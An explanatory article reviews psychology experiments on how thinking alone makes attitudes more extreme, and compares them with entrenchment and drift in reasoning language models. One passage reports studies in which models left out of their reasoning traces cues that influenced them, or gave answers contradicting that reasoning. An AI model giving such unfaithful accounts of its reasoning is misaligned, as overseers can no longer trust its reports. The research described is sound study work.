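# Attitude polarization from thinking alone, in people and in language models

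## What it means for thinking alone to make a view more extreme

Thinking about a person or an issue can make someone's opinion of it more extreme, even when they learn nothing new and have nobody to argue with. For example, a man who mildly dislikes a new colleague might think about her for a few minutes on the train home and end up disliking her much more, though he has heard nothing more about her. Psychologists have run experiments on this since the early 1970s. Researchers who study language models, the AI programs that produce text, now ask a related question about when writing out more reasoning before answering makes a model's answer worse, or merely firmer.

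### Attitudes, and what it takes for one to polarize

An attitude is a person's overall evaluation of something, from strongly against to strongly in favour. People can have attitudes toward almost anything, including other people, laws and paintings. The psychologists Tormala and Rucker (2025), in *Attitudes*, stress that an attitude is a summary. For example, a man may admire his colleague's work and resent her interruptions, and his attitude toward her combines the two.

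Researchers measure attitude change by asking people to rate their attitude on a scale, usually twice. Tesser and Cowan (1975), in *Thought and Number of Cognitions as Determinants of Attitude Change*, used a scale from −7 (strong dislike) to +7 (strong liking). Attitude polarization occurs when one person's attitude becomes more extreme in the direction it already had, as when someone moves from −2 to −4. A move from −2 to +5 also ends further from neutral, but it doesn't count because the person has switched from dislike to liking.

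Even under a single definition, polarization can be scored by counting how many attitudes polarized or by averaging how far they moved, and the two methods can give different results. If four people start at −2, and three move to −3 while the fourth moves to +3, three quarters of the attitudes have polarized. Yet the average shift is half a point in the opposite direction, because the one large reversal outweighs the three small shifts. Tesser and Cowan preferred the count for roughly this reason. It is good at detecting a small tendency that many people share, but it doesn't measure the size of the shifts.

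The mere thought effect is attitude polarization that occurs when people spend time thinking about something without getting new information. Tormala, Leone and Clarkson (2011), in *A self-validation perspective on the mere thought effect*, give the traditional explanation, which is that more time lets people produce more thoughts that agree with their attitude. Experimenters measure the effect as a difference between groups, because some ratings become more extreme the second time people are asked, whatever they do in between. The comparison group, called the distraction condition, is kept busy with another task so that it can't think about the object. Ford (2007), in *Attitude Change and Need for Cognition*, describes an experiment that Sadler and Tesser published in 1973, in which people either thought about a likeable or dislikeable partner or did something else. Ford also notes that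 thought sometimes weakens an attitude, so the effect is only a tendency.

People can form new beliefs by thinking, even without new information. Tesser and Cowan point out that people who know a few of someone's traits infer others. The man knows that his colleague interrupted him twice. He may conclude that she is arrogant, and from there that she is probably a poor listener with clients too. He then holds more beliefs about her than he did when he boarded, though he has received no new information. Lu (2015), in *A Little Knowledge Is a Dangerous Thing*, proposes that people may later mistake such extrapolations for things they actually learned.

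Polarization is therefore not in itself an error. A chess player who studies a position for ten minutes also receives no new information, but may rightly become far more certain that White is winning. Whether the man on the train has made a mistake depends on whether his inferences are good and whether he would have noticed reasons against his view.

Confirmation bias, the tendency to find, produce or favour reasons that support what one already believes, is relevant to the second condition. It describes how a person handles reasons, while polarization describes where the attitude ends up, and either can occur without the other. The man might think up only bad things about his colleague, find them all weak, and stay at −2. Or he might review everything he remembers fairly, find that most of it was bad, and become more negative. Mercier and Landemore (2012) hold in *Reasoning Is for Arguing*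 that reasoning evolved for persuading others and judging their arguments, and that the bias mostly affects the arguments people produce and much less how they judge the arguments of others. If so, a person thinking alone is more exposed to the bias, because all the arguments he has are his own.

Polarization from thinking alone is easy to confuse with two better-known kinds. One can occur when people read mixed evidence. In an experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), supporters and opponents of a policy read about two invented studies, one on each side. They more readily accepted the study that agreed with them, and their views ended up further apart. The experiment tested how people treat new information, which someone thinking alone doesn't receive. The other kind, group polarization, is the shift in views that follows a discussion, typically among people who already lean the same way.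 It has causes that are absent when someone thinks alone, such as hearing other people's arguments or wanting their approval.

### Extremity, confidence and accuracy

Thinking might change how strongly the man dislikes his colleague, how sure he is of his judgement, and how accurate that judgement is. Studies differ in which of these they measure, and a finding about one does not carry over to the others.

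How extreme an attitude is differs from how confidently it is held. A person can be certain that a colleague is mediocre, which is a moderate view, or can detest someone while admitting that they have met only twice, briefly. Mercier and Landemore treat extremity and confidence as separate results of reasoning alone, which leads to polarization in some experiments and in others to overconfidence, meaning that people are surer of their answers than their accuracy justifies. In a recent human experiment, the two may have moved in opposite directions. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports that participants who reflected on policies without the AI's guidance took more extreme stances afterwards, while their understanding of the policies fell. The paper treats the fall in understanding as a possible drop in overconfidence and leaves open how one exercise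 could have both effects.

Disliking someone is neither true nor false, so a study that records only likes and dislikes cannot show that thinking made anybody wrong. Suppose instead that the man estimates the probability that his colleague will miss her next deadline, and that his estimate rises from 70% to 90% as he thinks. A probability closer to 100% is both more extreme and more confident. The Brier score measures the accuracy of such a forecast as the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. His score improves from 0.09 to 0.01 if she misses the deadline, and worsens from 0.49 to 0.81 if she meets it. Over many such forecasts, the result depends on how often the events occur. If they occur 70% of the time, moving from 70% to 90% worsens his average score from 0.21 to 0.25. If they occur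 90% of the time, the same move improves it from 0.13 to 0.09.

A shift towards the extreme can be an improvement or a mistake, and you can't tell which from the shift alone. This matters particularly for language models. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, measure a model's belief by having another model read its output and assign a number between 0 and 1. This number mixes extremity with confidence, and it can measure accuracy only on questions whose answers someone can check.

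### One person's extremity and a population's spread

Opinion dispersion is how far apart the views in a population are. A common measure is the standard deviation, which is zero when everyone agrees. People often call dispersion polarization too, especially in politics, but it can change without anyone becoming more extreme, and it can stay the same while everyone does. Three invented groups of four people, with views rated on the scale from −7 to +7, show how.

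| Group | Before | After | Average distance from neutral | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on one side, all move outward | +1, +2, +3, +4 | +3, +4, +5, +6 | 2.5 → 4.5 | 1.1 → 1.1 |
| All agree, then two people cool off | +4, +4, +4, +4 | +4, +4, +1, +1 | 4.0 → 2.5 | 0 → 1.5 |
| Two camps move apart | −2, −2, +2, +2 | −4, −4, +4, +4 | 2.0 → 4.0 | 2.0 → 4.0 |

In the first group, every attitude has polarized but dispersion has not changed. For example, if everyone in an office mildly dislikes a new colleague and each person broods about her separately, they could all end up disliking her more while agreeing about her just as much. In the second group, dispersion has risen although nobody holds a more extreme view than before. Only in the third group do both increase, and there the average attitude is zero both times, so a researcher who looked only at the average would see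 no change. Experiments on mere thought therefore score each person against that person's own starting direction. For the same reason, a laboratory result about individuals does not by itself explain a divided country, because people would also have to start on different sides.

### How a reasoning model uses its own text

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for each possible next token based on the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Because the pick usually involves chance, the same question can lead to different answers on different runs.

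A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called its reasoning trace, before it answers. According to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), developers usually train the model on examples first and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to answers that a program could verify as correct. In the resulting traces, the model tends to break a problem into parts, work through them, and go back over earlier steps before settling on an answer. Hu and colleagues also report evidence that this rechecking mostly confirms the earlier steps and rarely changes the final answer.

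Since each new token depends on the text already there, an early sentence in a reasoning trace can affect everything after it. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, tested this on a small model solving mathematics problems. At 90 points where the model already had the correct answer, they inserted a sentence into its trace announcing an earlier error and presenting a wrong answer as the right one. When they made the model answer immediately, it gave the planted answer 64% of the time and the correct one only 32% of the time. When they let it continue reasoning, it ended with the correct answer about 94% of the time, almost the same as without the false hint. So the earlier text had a strong effect, but at least in this setting the model could recover by reasoning further.

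The reasoning budget is the amount of reasoning text a model is allowed or told to produce before answering. The simple way to vary it is to cap the length. Telling the model to answer directly is less reliable, since Hu and colleagues cite cases where models reasoned anyway. Zhou and colleagues capped most traces at 4,096 tokens. Every 512 tokens they also took a copy, closed off the reasoning in the copy and asked for an answer, while the original continued. The copy's answer shows what the model would have answered had it stopped at that point, and researchers generally mean this kind of answer when they compare a model's "first" answer with its last. They could also restart several times from the same half-finished trace and see how often the runs kept the same answer. This can't be done with the man on the train, because he cannot think about his colleague for three minutes, report his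 view, and then live through minutes four to ten several times.

A trace does not reliably show how the model reached its answer, though. Hu and colleagues review studies in which models left out cues that were shown to have influenced them, or gave an answer that contradicted their own reasoning. Tesser and Cowan had a similar difficulty with people. Their groups differed in their ratings but not in the thoughts they listed, and Tesser and Cowan suspected that the lists were the problem.

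### Entrenchment and drift

Longer reasoning can go wrong in two ways. It can cause entrenchment, making a first answer firmer whether or not it is right, or drift, moving a model away from a first answer that was better.

Entrenchment is the closer relative of the mere thought effect. It is hard to establish from a single case, because a model that starts at 80% and ends at 86% may have found a good argument. He and colleagues therefore look for a pattern over many questions. They start from the martingale property of rational belief, which is that a belief should not, on average, move in a direction that one could have predicted from the belief itself. If a forecaster's 80% beliefs regularly become 86% after some thought, the forecaster should have started at 86%. They measure the model's belief at the start and end of its output, and fit a straight line that predicts the change from the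 starting value. The slope of that line is their Martingale Score. A slope of zero fits the martingale property, and a positive slope means that higher starting beliefs tend to gain more, or lose less. For example, with a slope of 0.2 and a line that crosses zero at 50%, a belief of 80% would rise to 86% on average and a belief of 20% would fall to 14%, so both would become more extreme.

Drift looks like the opposite, since the model gives up its position, as if the man had been right to like his colleague and then talked himself out of it. *Know When to Stop* (2026) describes two competition mathematics problems on which a model found the correct solution partway through its trace, abandoned it for other approaches, and ran out of tokens without giving a final answer. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) studies such failures by comparing the last point at which the model's answer was correct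 with the wrong answer at the end, to identify the kind of error made in between, such as a mistake in calculation or logic.

Zhou and colleagues explain drift by comparing the chance that the answer a model would give now is correct with the chance, at the same point in the trace, that its eventual answer will be correct. If these are 75% and 50%, further reasoning is expected to lower accuracy by 25 percentage points. If they are 25% and 50%, it is expected to raise accuracy by 25 points, even though the forecast for the final answer is the same. They use "drift" for the expected change from one step to the next, whether good or bad, while others use it only for harmful change. On the mathematics problems Zhou and colleagues studied, harmful drift was real but uncommon. Starting from points where the small model already had a correct answer, further reasoning lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage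 points on average, and a few problems accounted for most of the loss.

The effect of entrenchment or drift on accuracy depends on the model's first answer. Entrenchment keeps a model from correcting a wrong answer, but it doesn't lower accuracy when the answer was right, though it may still add overconfidence. Drift does harm only when the model abandons a better answer, and the same willingness to change answers lets it fix a bad one. Inverse scaling in test-time compute, meaning accuracy that falls as the reasoning budget rises, therefore cannot come from entrenchment alone if the model merely keeps the answers it started with. Some answers have to get worse with more reasoning, or the comparison has to be between different sets of problems.

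## Experiments that compare thinking with distraction

Abraham Tesser, a social psychologist at the University of Georgia, and his colleagues developed the experimental comparison between thinking and distraction in the early 1970s. Most later experiments on the mere thought effect use variations of their design.

### The model experiment

Tesser and Cowan recruited 64 students from introductory psychology courses. They described 60 imaginary people on separate cards, using either four or eight adjectives for each. They took the adjectives from a published list of 555 trait words rated for likeability, and combined them so that half of the people were likeable and half were not.

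Each student read 30 cards of the same length and rated how much they liked each person described, on the scale from −7 to +7. The experimenter then chose four of these people, two whom the student had rated +3 or +4 and two whom the student had rated −3 or −4. These moderate first ratings left room for movement in both directions, which a rating of +7 or −7 would not have done.

The student then took one of the four cards, formed an overall impression of the person and gave the card back. For the next 90 seconds, half of the students concentrated on the person. The experimenter suggested that they consider what characteristics he would have, what other people would think of him and how they felt about him. The other half, in the distraction condition, worked on a multiple-choice general information quiz. Each student then rated the person again, wrote down any thoughts about him and moved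 on to the next card. When the experimenters asked at the end what the study was about, no student guessed.

Each condition had 32 students who each rated four people, giving 128 second ratings per condition. Tesser and Cowan counted 52% of the attitudes (67) as polarized after thought, compared with 39% (50) after distraction. The gap was about the same for liked and disliked people, so thinking had not simply made the students kinder or harsher.

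Without the 90 seconds of thought, 39% of attitudes became more extreme, so thought accounts for about 13 extra polarized ratings in every hundred. Roughly three quarters of the attitudes that polarized in the thought group would probably have polarized anyway.

The entire gap came from students who had seen only four adjectives. Tesser and Cowan thought this was because a short description leaves more room to infer other traits. They also reported how far the ratings moved on average, in scale points. In the table, a positive number means ratings moved away from neutral.

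| Length of description | After thought | After distraction |
|---|---|---|
| Four adjectives | +0.53 | −0.34 |
| Eight adjectives | −0.125 | −0.125 |

With four adjectives, thinking left students nearly 0.9 of a point further from neutral than distraction did, on a scale spanning 14 points. With eight adjectives, the two groups did not differ, and both moved slightly towards neutral.

### What the scores leave out

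Tesser and Cowan's count does not account for how many ratings moved inward. Suppose that distracted students' ratings move outward 30% of the time and inward 30% of the time, and that thinking only makes ratings less stable, so that 45% move outward and 45% move inward. The count rises from 30% to 45%, but attitudes have not become more extreme on average. Such an effect is plausible because someone who has just reconsidered a person has more reason to give a new rating than someone who has been doing a quiz and remembers only the old one.

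The averages help check whether extra variability explains the result, because equal inward and outward moves cancel out. With four adjectives, the averages show a gap in the same direction as the counts, so extra variability cannot be the whole explanation. Some later researchers changed the scoring to −1 for an inward move, 0 for no change and +1 for an outward move. Both of the invented groups above would average zero on that score.

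The averages also show that distracted students became milder, and a likely reason is regression to the mean, the tendency of things selected for an extreme measurement to be less extreme when measured again. A rating depends partly on the student's opinion of the person and partly on chance, such as which card came just before. When an experimenter selects the cards a student rated +4, some will have been rated that high partly by chance, which is unlikely to raise their ratings again. If most of a student's ratings are closer to neutral than 3 or 4, the second ratings of the selected cards will be milder on average.

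Regression should affect both groups alike, since the experimenter chose cards in the same way for both and assigned students to them at random. It therefore does not explain why the groups differ. With four adjectives, the gap was almost 0.9 of a point, of which about three fifths came from thinkers becoming more extreme and two fifths from distracted students becoming milder. But if regression moved everyone a third of a point toward the middle of the scale, the effect of thinking was larger than the 0.53 points by which thinkers became more extreme.

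However, the quiz itself may have affected attitudes. Tesser and Cowan considered whether distraction might make first impressions milder by causing people to forget some of the details behind them. They thought this unlikely because earlier studies suggested that people more readily forget details that conflict with their attitude. The experiment had no third group that rated each person again straight away, without time to think or a quiz, which would have helped to settle the matter. It therefore shows that thought leaves attitudes more extreme than a quiz does, which is a slightly weaker claim than that thought makes them more extreme.

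The statistical evidence for the overall gap is weak. Tesser and Cowan reported an F value of 4.02, where F compares the difference between groups with the variation among the students within them. In an experiment of this size, F has to exceed about 4.01 to count as significant by the usual standard, which is that chance alone would produce a difference that large less than one time in twenty. If the true difference were exactly as large as the one Tesser and Cowan saw, a repeat with 64 new students would reach significance only about half the time. Reaching it four times in five would take about twice as many students.

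The evidence for the gap with four adjectives is stronger (F = 10.05), but it comes from only 32 students, 16 in each condition. Tesser and Cowan chose the count as their main measure partly because it had proved more sensitive in earlier experiments and partly because preliminary analyses of their own data favoured it. Choosing a measure after looking at the data makes chance differences more likely to look significant. The effect of that choice is probably small here, since the averages also show a significant, though weaker, gap with four adjectives (F = 4.51).

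### Other early experiments and the effect of time

Tesser and Cowan were following up the first experiment in the series, which Sadler and Tesser published in 1973. Its participants met a partner over an intercom. The partner was a recording that complimented some participants and criticised others, which gave them a more personal reason to like or dislike him than a list of adjectives could. Gladding (2008) reports in *Structure on Attitude Polarization* that participants who had time to think about a likeable partner ended up liking him more than distracted participants did, and those who thought about a dislikeable partner ended up liking him less.

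Sadler and Tesser also asked participants to list their thoughts and mark each one as positive, negative or neutral. Participants who had been free to think listed more thoughts that agreed with their attitude than distracted participants did, and just as many that disagreed with it. This fits the traditional explanation of the effect. Tesser and Cowan found no such difference, which they attributed partly to setting no time limit for writing. Their distracted students reported more change in their feelings about the person during the writing than the thinkers did. Writing the list may have given the distracted students a chance to think about the person, which the quiz had prevented.

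Tesser and Johnson (1974), in *Dependence and thought as determinants of interpersonal hostility*, tested the idea against dissonance theory. Their participants started out disliking another person, and the experiment varied how much they depended on that person and how much opportunity they had to think. Tesser and Johnson assumed that people think more about someone they depend on, so they expected dependence and time to think to strengthen the dislike. According to dissonance theory, people adjust their attitudes to get rid of uncomfortable conflicts, so participants who had to rely on someone they disliked should come to dislike him less, especially with time to think. The results did not completely fit either account, though Tesser and Johnson judged that they fit their own prediction better.

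In 1975 Tesser and Conlee reported three experiments, with 211 students in all, that varied how long people had to think about political and social issues and news photographs. The longer people thought, the more likely their attitudes were to polarize. Gladding describes a steady rise in polarization between 30 and 90 seconds of thought and a larger one between 90 and 180 seconds. This does not necessarily mean that polarization speeds up, because the second interval is 30 seconds longer and would show a larger rise even at a constant rate.

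Experiments that vary how long people think do not need a distraction task. If people who think for three minutes polarize more than people who think for 30 seconds, the difference cannot be due to a distraction making people forget something. However, Tormala and colleagues found that the effect reverses when people have too much time, and they linked the reversal to the difficulty of retrieving more thoughts. Tesser and Conlee's result therefore does not show that more thinking time always increases polarization.

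Tesser reviewed the findings in 1978, and later researchers usually cite that review as the standard account of the effect. According to Lu, the review mainly argues that thinking about an object changes people's beliefs about it, so that the beliefs fit their first attitude better and the attitude becomes more extreme. Lu also writes that researchers had reported the effect for a range of objects, including paintings, risky actions and people's views of themselves. In Tesser's 1976 experiment on paintings, people who thought about a picture polarized more than people who were distracted, whether or not the picture was still in the room.

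This variety makes it unlikely that the effect appears only when participants rate imaginary people from a few adjectives. It is weaker evidence that other laboratories would find the same effect, since Tesser worked on most of the early experiments that Lu cites.

### Thinking compared with reading, writing and repeating

Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, compared thinking about an issue with reading evidence on both sides of it, as participants had done in the experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper. They argued that researchers had not distinguished between two kinds of change. Moving from a moderate position to a more extreme one was, in their view, genuine polarization, while moving from neutral to moderate was better called articulating a position. When they separated the two, they found that genuine polarization occurred infrequently after people read mixed evidence.

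Kuhn and Lao also offered data suggesting that people's attitudes change in such experiments because they engage with the topic, and that the new evidence is not needed. This would mean that some of the polarization other researchers have attributed to a biased reading of evidence is the mere thought effect, because anyone who reads two studies about an issue also spends several minutes thinking about it. Kuhn and Lao's distinction between the two changes matters less for experiments like Tesser and Cowan's, in which attitudes start at 3 or 4 points, so nobody begins neutral.

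Merely stating an attitude may polarize it too. Brauer and colleagues (1995) describe an experiment by Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992) in which participants gave their views on some political issues more often than on others. The more often they responded to an issue, the more extreme their attitude toward it became. Measuring an attitude twice could therefore cause some of the polarization a study finds. In Tesser and Cowan's experiment this effect should cancel out, because the thinkers and the distracted students gave the same number of ratings. It would not in a study where a single group rated something, thought about it and rated it again.

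Liu and Latane (1998), in *Extremitization of Attitudes*, compared thinking, listing thoughts and discussion in one experiment. The 240 undergraduates attended four sessions over two weeks, which covered both political and personal issues. Participants who listed their thoughts had more extreme attitudes at the end of the first session than at the initial measurement. Those who discussed the issue by email polarized most consistently. Thinking alone produced no polarization. Liu and Latane treated it as a control condition in which people just expressed their attitude repeatedly.

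This is among the published results that are hardest to reconcile with the classic effect. The condition that had no effect is also the one closest to the man on the train, who thinks about his colleague without writing anything down. Tesser and Conlee did find polarization on political and social issues, so the result can't easily be explained by students having settled political views that a few minutes of thought will hardly move. It is also unclear how hard people in a control condition were thinking. Listing thoughts forces a person to produce some, but researchers can't tell whether a student sitting quietly is thinking about the death penalty or something else.

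Liu and Latane also found that the polarization from the first session had not worn off two weeks later, but that further sessions did not add to it. Attitudes in this experiment therefore did not keep moving toward the end of the scale, as they would if each spell of thinking pushed them a little further.

### Replications and failures

Many experiments since 1978, including those of Tormala and colleagues in 2011, have found the mere thought effect. Christopher Leone, a coauthor of the 2011 paper, helped Tesser and Johnson run their participants in 1974 and has published on the effect ever since. He also supervised two student projects at the University of North Florida that found no effect of thinking time.

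Gladding, one of the students, ran 159 undergraduates through a procedure much like Tesser and Cowan's, with statements about international issues in place of imaginary people. Participants rated 35 statements, and the experimenter picked four on which they had moderate views. Participants then thought about each of the four for either 30 or 90 seconds and rated it again. Gladding used the score that subtracts inward moves and summed it over the four issues, for a possible range of −4 to +4. The two groups averaged 0.09 and −0.12, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .49). The paper is inconsistent about which group had the lower average, though this hardly matters with a difference this small. Gladding's summary assigns the lower average to the 90-second group, while the subgroup breakdown implies the opposite.

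Participants in the same experiment listed their beliefs about each issue and marked which ones supported it. In both groups, about 69% of the beliefs agreed with the participant's initial attitude. People's thoughts were one-sided after 30 seconds and were no more one-sided after 90 seconds.

Ford compared 45 with 90 seconds of thought in 151 students, who considered groups of people described by adjectives. The average score was 0.48 after the shorter time and 0.28 after the longer one, the reverse of what the theory predicts, though the difference was again not significant (p about .15). The experiment was not a pure test of thinking without new information, because after the first ratings the experimenter told the students that the groups were either freedom fighters or rebel insurgents, and explained what that meant. Initially favourable attitudes tended to become less favourable when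 the label was "rebel insurgents", a sensible response to learning that the group wanted to overthrow a democracy.

Each project had about 75 students for each thinking time. Experiments of this size would detect an effect of extra time more than four times out of five if it were as large, relative to the differences among students, as Tesser and Cowan's overall gap. The failures are therefore evidence against a large effect of thinking longer. They are weaker evidence about the effect of thinking compared with not thinking, because neither project had a distraction condition, and most of the effect may already have occurred after 30 or 45 seconds of thought.

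Both papers appeared in the university's own journal of student work, whereas most of the experiments that found the effect appeared in psychology journals. Researchers are generally less likely to submit experiments that find no effect, and journals are less likely to accept them. There may well be other failures that were never published, in which case the published record makes the effect look more dependable than it is.

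Another worry is that participants may notice cues about what the experimenter hopes to see and act accordingly. Psychologists call these cues demand characteristics. Studies have disagreed about whether thinking polarizes people more when they are low or high in need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. According to Lu, people low in it polarize more when experimenters explicitly instruct them to think about the object, and people high in it polarize more when experimenters only give them time to think. Lassiter and Apple (1998), in *Need for cognition and thought-induced attitude polarization*, provide evidence that demand characteristics may explain the first result but not the second.

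The same doubt applies to Tesser and Cowan, who explicitly told participants to think. Gladding and Ford each went further in their scripts, telling every participant just before the second rating that people's feelings sometimes change even in so short a time. Someone who had just thought hard about an issue could easily take this as a hint. No student in Tesser and Cowan's study guessed the hypothesis, but this only partly answers the doubt, because a person can respond to a hint without being able to say what the experiment is about. Still, Lassiter and Apple's results suggest that hints don't explain the whole effect, since people who enjoy thinking seem to polarize even when nobody has told them to think.

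Most of these participants were American undergraduates, and many took part for course credit. Decker and Lord's 2023 study, which they described for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, included people of all ages and education levels. Decker and Lord asked respondents what personality traits they would expect in people on each side of the disputes over abortion and over athletes kneeling during the American national anthem. Respondents attributed very good traits to their own side and very bad traits to the other, and their opinions on the issues became more extreme. The study extends the idea beyond students but does not replicate the classic experiment, because the researchers told people what to think about. Comparing one's own side with the other is likely to be more divisive than thinking about an issue in general.

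The early experiments also predate preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypothesis and analysis plan before collecting data. Preregistration would have ruled out the sort of choice Tesser and Cowan made between two ways of scoring. Larger experiments on political opinions exist, including a survey experiment by the political scientist Jack Blumenau. But no one appears to have run a preregistered repeat of the original comparison, with the same cards, the same 90 seconds and a group that rates each person again immediately.

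## Experiments on what kind of thinking polarizes

In Tesser's account of the mere thought effect, beliefs can come to fit an attitude better. According to Lu, thinkers produce new beliefs that agree with their attitude, reinterpret beliefs that conflict with it, and suppress or forget some of the conflicting ones. Other explanations don't require beliefs to change. Thinking may only make people more confident in their thoughts, or let them repeat their attitude to themselves.

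### Adding beliefs

Tesser and Cowan varied the length of their descriptions to test whether people add beliefs. Thinking polarized attitudes only when the description had four adjectives. They had expected a short description to leave more room for inferences and to give each one more weight, because the inference was less likely to repeat something the student had already read.

The students' own reports partly support this. They said thinking had changed their feelings more when four adjectives described the person than when eight did. Those who thought about a person described by four adjectives also reported going beyond the description the most, although that difference could easily be due to chance.

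The thoughts participants listed are harder to reconcile with the theory, since neither thinking nor the length of the description affected them. Tesser and Cowan argued that someone who has read eight adjectives about a person must hold more beliefs about him than someone who has read four, so a measure that misses this difference probably also misses a few extra inferences. This is reasonable, but the experiment still provides no direct evidence that anyone added a belief. Tesser and Cowan also tried to vary how well the adjectives in each description fitted together, but this had no detectable effect on the ratings or on a measure meant to check that the variation had worked.

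Sadler and Tesser's experiment is better evidence because the participants who spent time thinking listed more agreeing thoughts. But they didn't list fewer conflicting ones, so the experiment doesn't support the idea that people also lose conflicting beliefs.

Adding beliefs doesn't always make an attitude more extreme. Suppose the man on the train has three beliefs about his colleague and infers three more, each worth −2. If his attitude is the sum of these values, it moves from −6 to −12. If it is their average, it stays at −2, and new beliefs can make him more hostile only if they are more negative on average than the old ones.

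### Mistaking guesses for facts

Lu studied how people add these more extreme beliefs by extrapolating, or guessing unknown qualities from known ones. Lu wanted to understand "lone wolf" terrorists, who become radical without any substantial connection to an extremist organisation.

In Lu's first experiment, 115 undergraduates read twelve statements about the students of an invented foreign university. Nine were moderately negative, such as that the students bitterly competed with others, and three were moderately positive. About half then rated how likely these students were to have each of twelve further qualities, six very positive and six very negative. The others solved algebra problems. Everyone then reported their attitude on a scale from −5 to +5 and took a memory test, in which they picked out the original statements from a list of 48.

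The participants who extrapolated thought the very negative qualities likely and the very positive ones unlikely, and they ended up with more negative attitudes than the algebra group. In the memory test, they also tended to mistake the very negative qualities for original statements. In a second experiment, 117 students listed their thoughts just before reporting their attitude, instead of taking the memory test, and rated those thoughts from very negative to very positive.

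| Measure | After extrapolating | After algebra |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude, first experiment | −2.67 | −1.91 |
| Very negative qualities misremembered as original, minus very positive ones | 1.58 | −0.11 |
| Attitude, second experiment | −2.30 | −1.56 |
| Average rating of listed thoughts | −2.08 | −0.81 |

In each experiment, Lu tested whether the additional measure could account for the gap in attitudes. Once Lu adjusted for memory errors, or for how negative the thoughts were, extrapolation had no detectable effect of its own. This kind of analysis can't establish causation. The memory test came after the attitude report, so people who had come to dislike the foreign students may have found nasty statements about them more familiar. In reply, Lu cites a 2012 paper by Frye and colleagues, in which creating memory errors of this kind changed people's attitudes, but changing their attitudes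 did not create the errors.

The attitude gaps are also uncertain. They were about 0.4 standard deviations and only just significant (p = .03 and p = .049). If the true effect were that size, two experiments with this many students would both reach significance only about a third of the time. Lu thanks an assistant in the acknowledgements for running "the successful studies", which suggests there may also have been unsuccessful ones.

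Lu's experiments also differ from solitary thought because Lu gave participants the extreme qualities to consider, whereas the man on the train would have to come up with them himself. Participants reported their attitude only once, so the experiments compare two groups but don't show that anyone's attitude changed.

### Reinterpreting what is already known

Thinking can also change what a known fact seems to mean. If his colleague interrupted him twice, the man could attribute it to enthusiasm or contempt. Lu reports that in another experiment by Tesser and Cowan, published in 1977, thought polarized attitudes more when the facts that conflicted with a person's attitude were ambiguous.

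Lu suggests that the participants who extrapolated may also have reinterpreted the original statements. If they had only added some very negative thoughts to their moderate ones, their thought ratings should have varied more than the algebra group's. Instead, the ratings were more negative overall and varied about as much. However, the argument depends on whether each person's list mixed mild thoughts with severe ones, and Lu's figures show only how much participants' average ratings differed from each other.

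### Knowing a lot about a subject

Psychologists call an organised body of knowledge about a subject a schema. On Tesser's account, thought should polarize attitudes more when people have a richer schema, because they need knowledge to make inferences from. Tesser and Leone (1977), in *Cognitive schemas and thought as determinants of attitude change*, tested this with topics that men and women were likely to know different amounts about. Lu reports that thinking made women's attitudes more extreme towards women's fashion items but not towards football, while the reverse was true of men. The two groups probably also differed in how much they cared about each topic, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge.

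The psychologist Patricia Linville argued that the more people know about a group, whether their own or another, the more moderate their judgments of its members should be (summarised in Jussim et al., 1987). White people, for example, usually have more contact with other white people than with black people, and so judge other white people on more dimensions. When those dimensions are independent, the overall evaluation should be less extreme.

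The theory follows from averaging. Suppose someone rates people as either +3 or −3 on each dimension, with equal probability. If the person uses only one dimension, every evaluation is 3 points from neutral. If the person averages four independent dimensions, good and bad qualities often cancel out, and the average distance from neutral falls to about 1.1 points. But if the dimensions always agree, so that anyone clever is also kind, honest and funny, the evaluation stays 3 points from neutral no matter how many dimensions the person averages.

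Lu reports Millar and Tesser (1986) found that complex schemas led to more polarization only when people were strongly committed to them, because commitment made the schemas' dimensions highly correlated. Experts whose beliefs all support the same side have no conflicting considerations to moderate their views. This would explain why, as Brauer et al. (2004) note, some studies found experts to be more moderate than other people and others found them to be more extreme.

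### Becoming more confident in one's thoughts

Tormala and colleagues proposed that time to think also makes people more confident that their thoughts are right. If two people each had five negative thoughts about a colleague, the one who trusted those thoughts more would come to dislike her more. In the first of their three experiments, confidence helped explain the effect of thinking time independently of the thoughts themselves.

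In their other two experiments, the effect reversed when people had too much time to think and found it hard to come up with more thoughts, and a change in confidence accounted for this reversal. Someone who struggles to think of another reason to dislike a colleague may conclude that there aren't many, and begin to doubt the ones he has. In a 1997 study by other researchers, which Lu cites, people who found it hard to think of an object's good points similarly took this as a sign that it had few.

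The reversal is the best evidence that confidence matters. If polarization depended only on the number of agreeing thoughts, extra time might stop increasing it once people ran out of such thoughts, but it would not make attitudes milder.

Confidence doesn't always favour a person's first view, because they can also be confident in thoughts that conflict with it. *Motivated Reflection on Attitude-Inconsistent Information* (Clarkson, Valente and colleagues, 2013) studied people who were afraid of being wrong, either by temperament or because of the situation. These people dwelt more on thoughts that conflicted with their attitude. Some accepted the conflicting thoughts and became more moderate, while others refuted them and became more extreme, depending on how confident they were in their thoughts.

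### Repeating an attitude

Someone who thinks about an issue may also just be repeating their attitude to themselves. Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992), in *Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Extremity*, suggested that this could explain the mere thought effect, though they had no direct evidence that people do it. Their experiments had people repeat their attitudes openly.

In the first experiment, 150 students answered questions about some political issues more often than others. Half chose between two words, such as "good" and "bad", and half used a nine-point scale. Everyone then rated the issues on a 29-point scale. Among the students who had chosen between words, attitudes were more extreme on the issues that had come up more often. Among those who had used the nine-point scale, repetition made no difference. Downing and colleagues think these students remembered roughly how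 extreme their earlier ratings had been and kept to them. However, the difference between the two groups was not quite significant (p = .08).

In the second experiment, 61 students said aloud how they felt about some issues. Their attitudes averaged 7.98 points from neutral, out of a possible 14, on issues they had not spoken about, and 9.08 on issues they had spoken about five times. Their spoken answers also tended to become more extreme and less detailed with repetition, though neither trend was quite statistically significant. The man on the train might begin with "she interrupts people, but she's good at her job" and after a few repetitions say only "she's rude".

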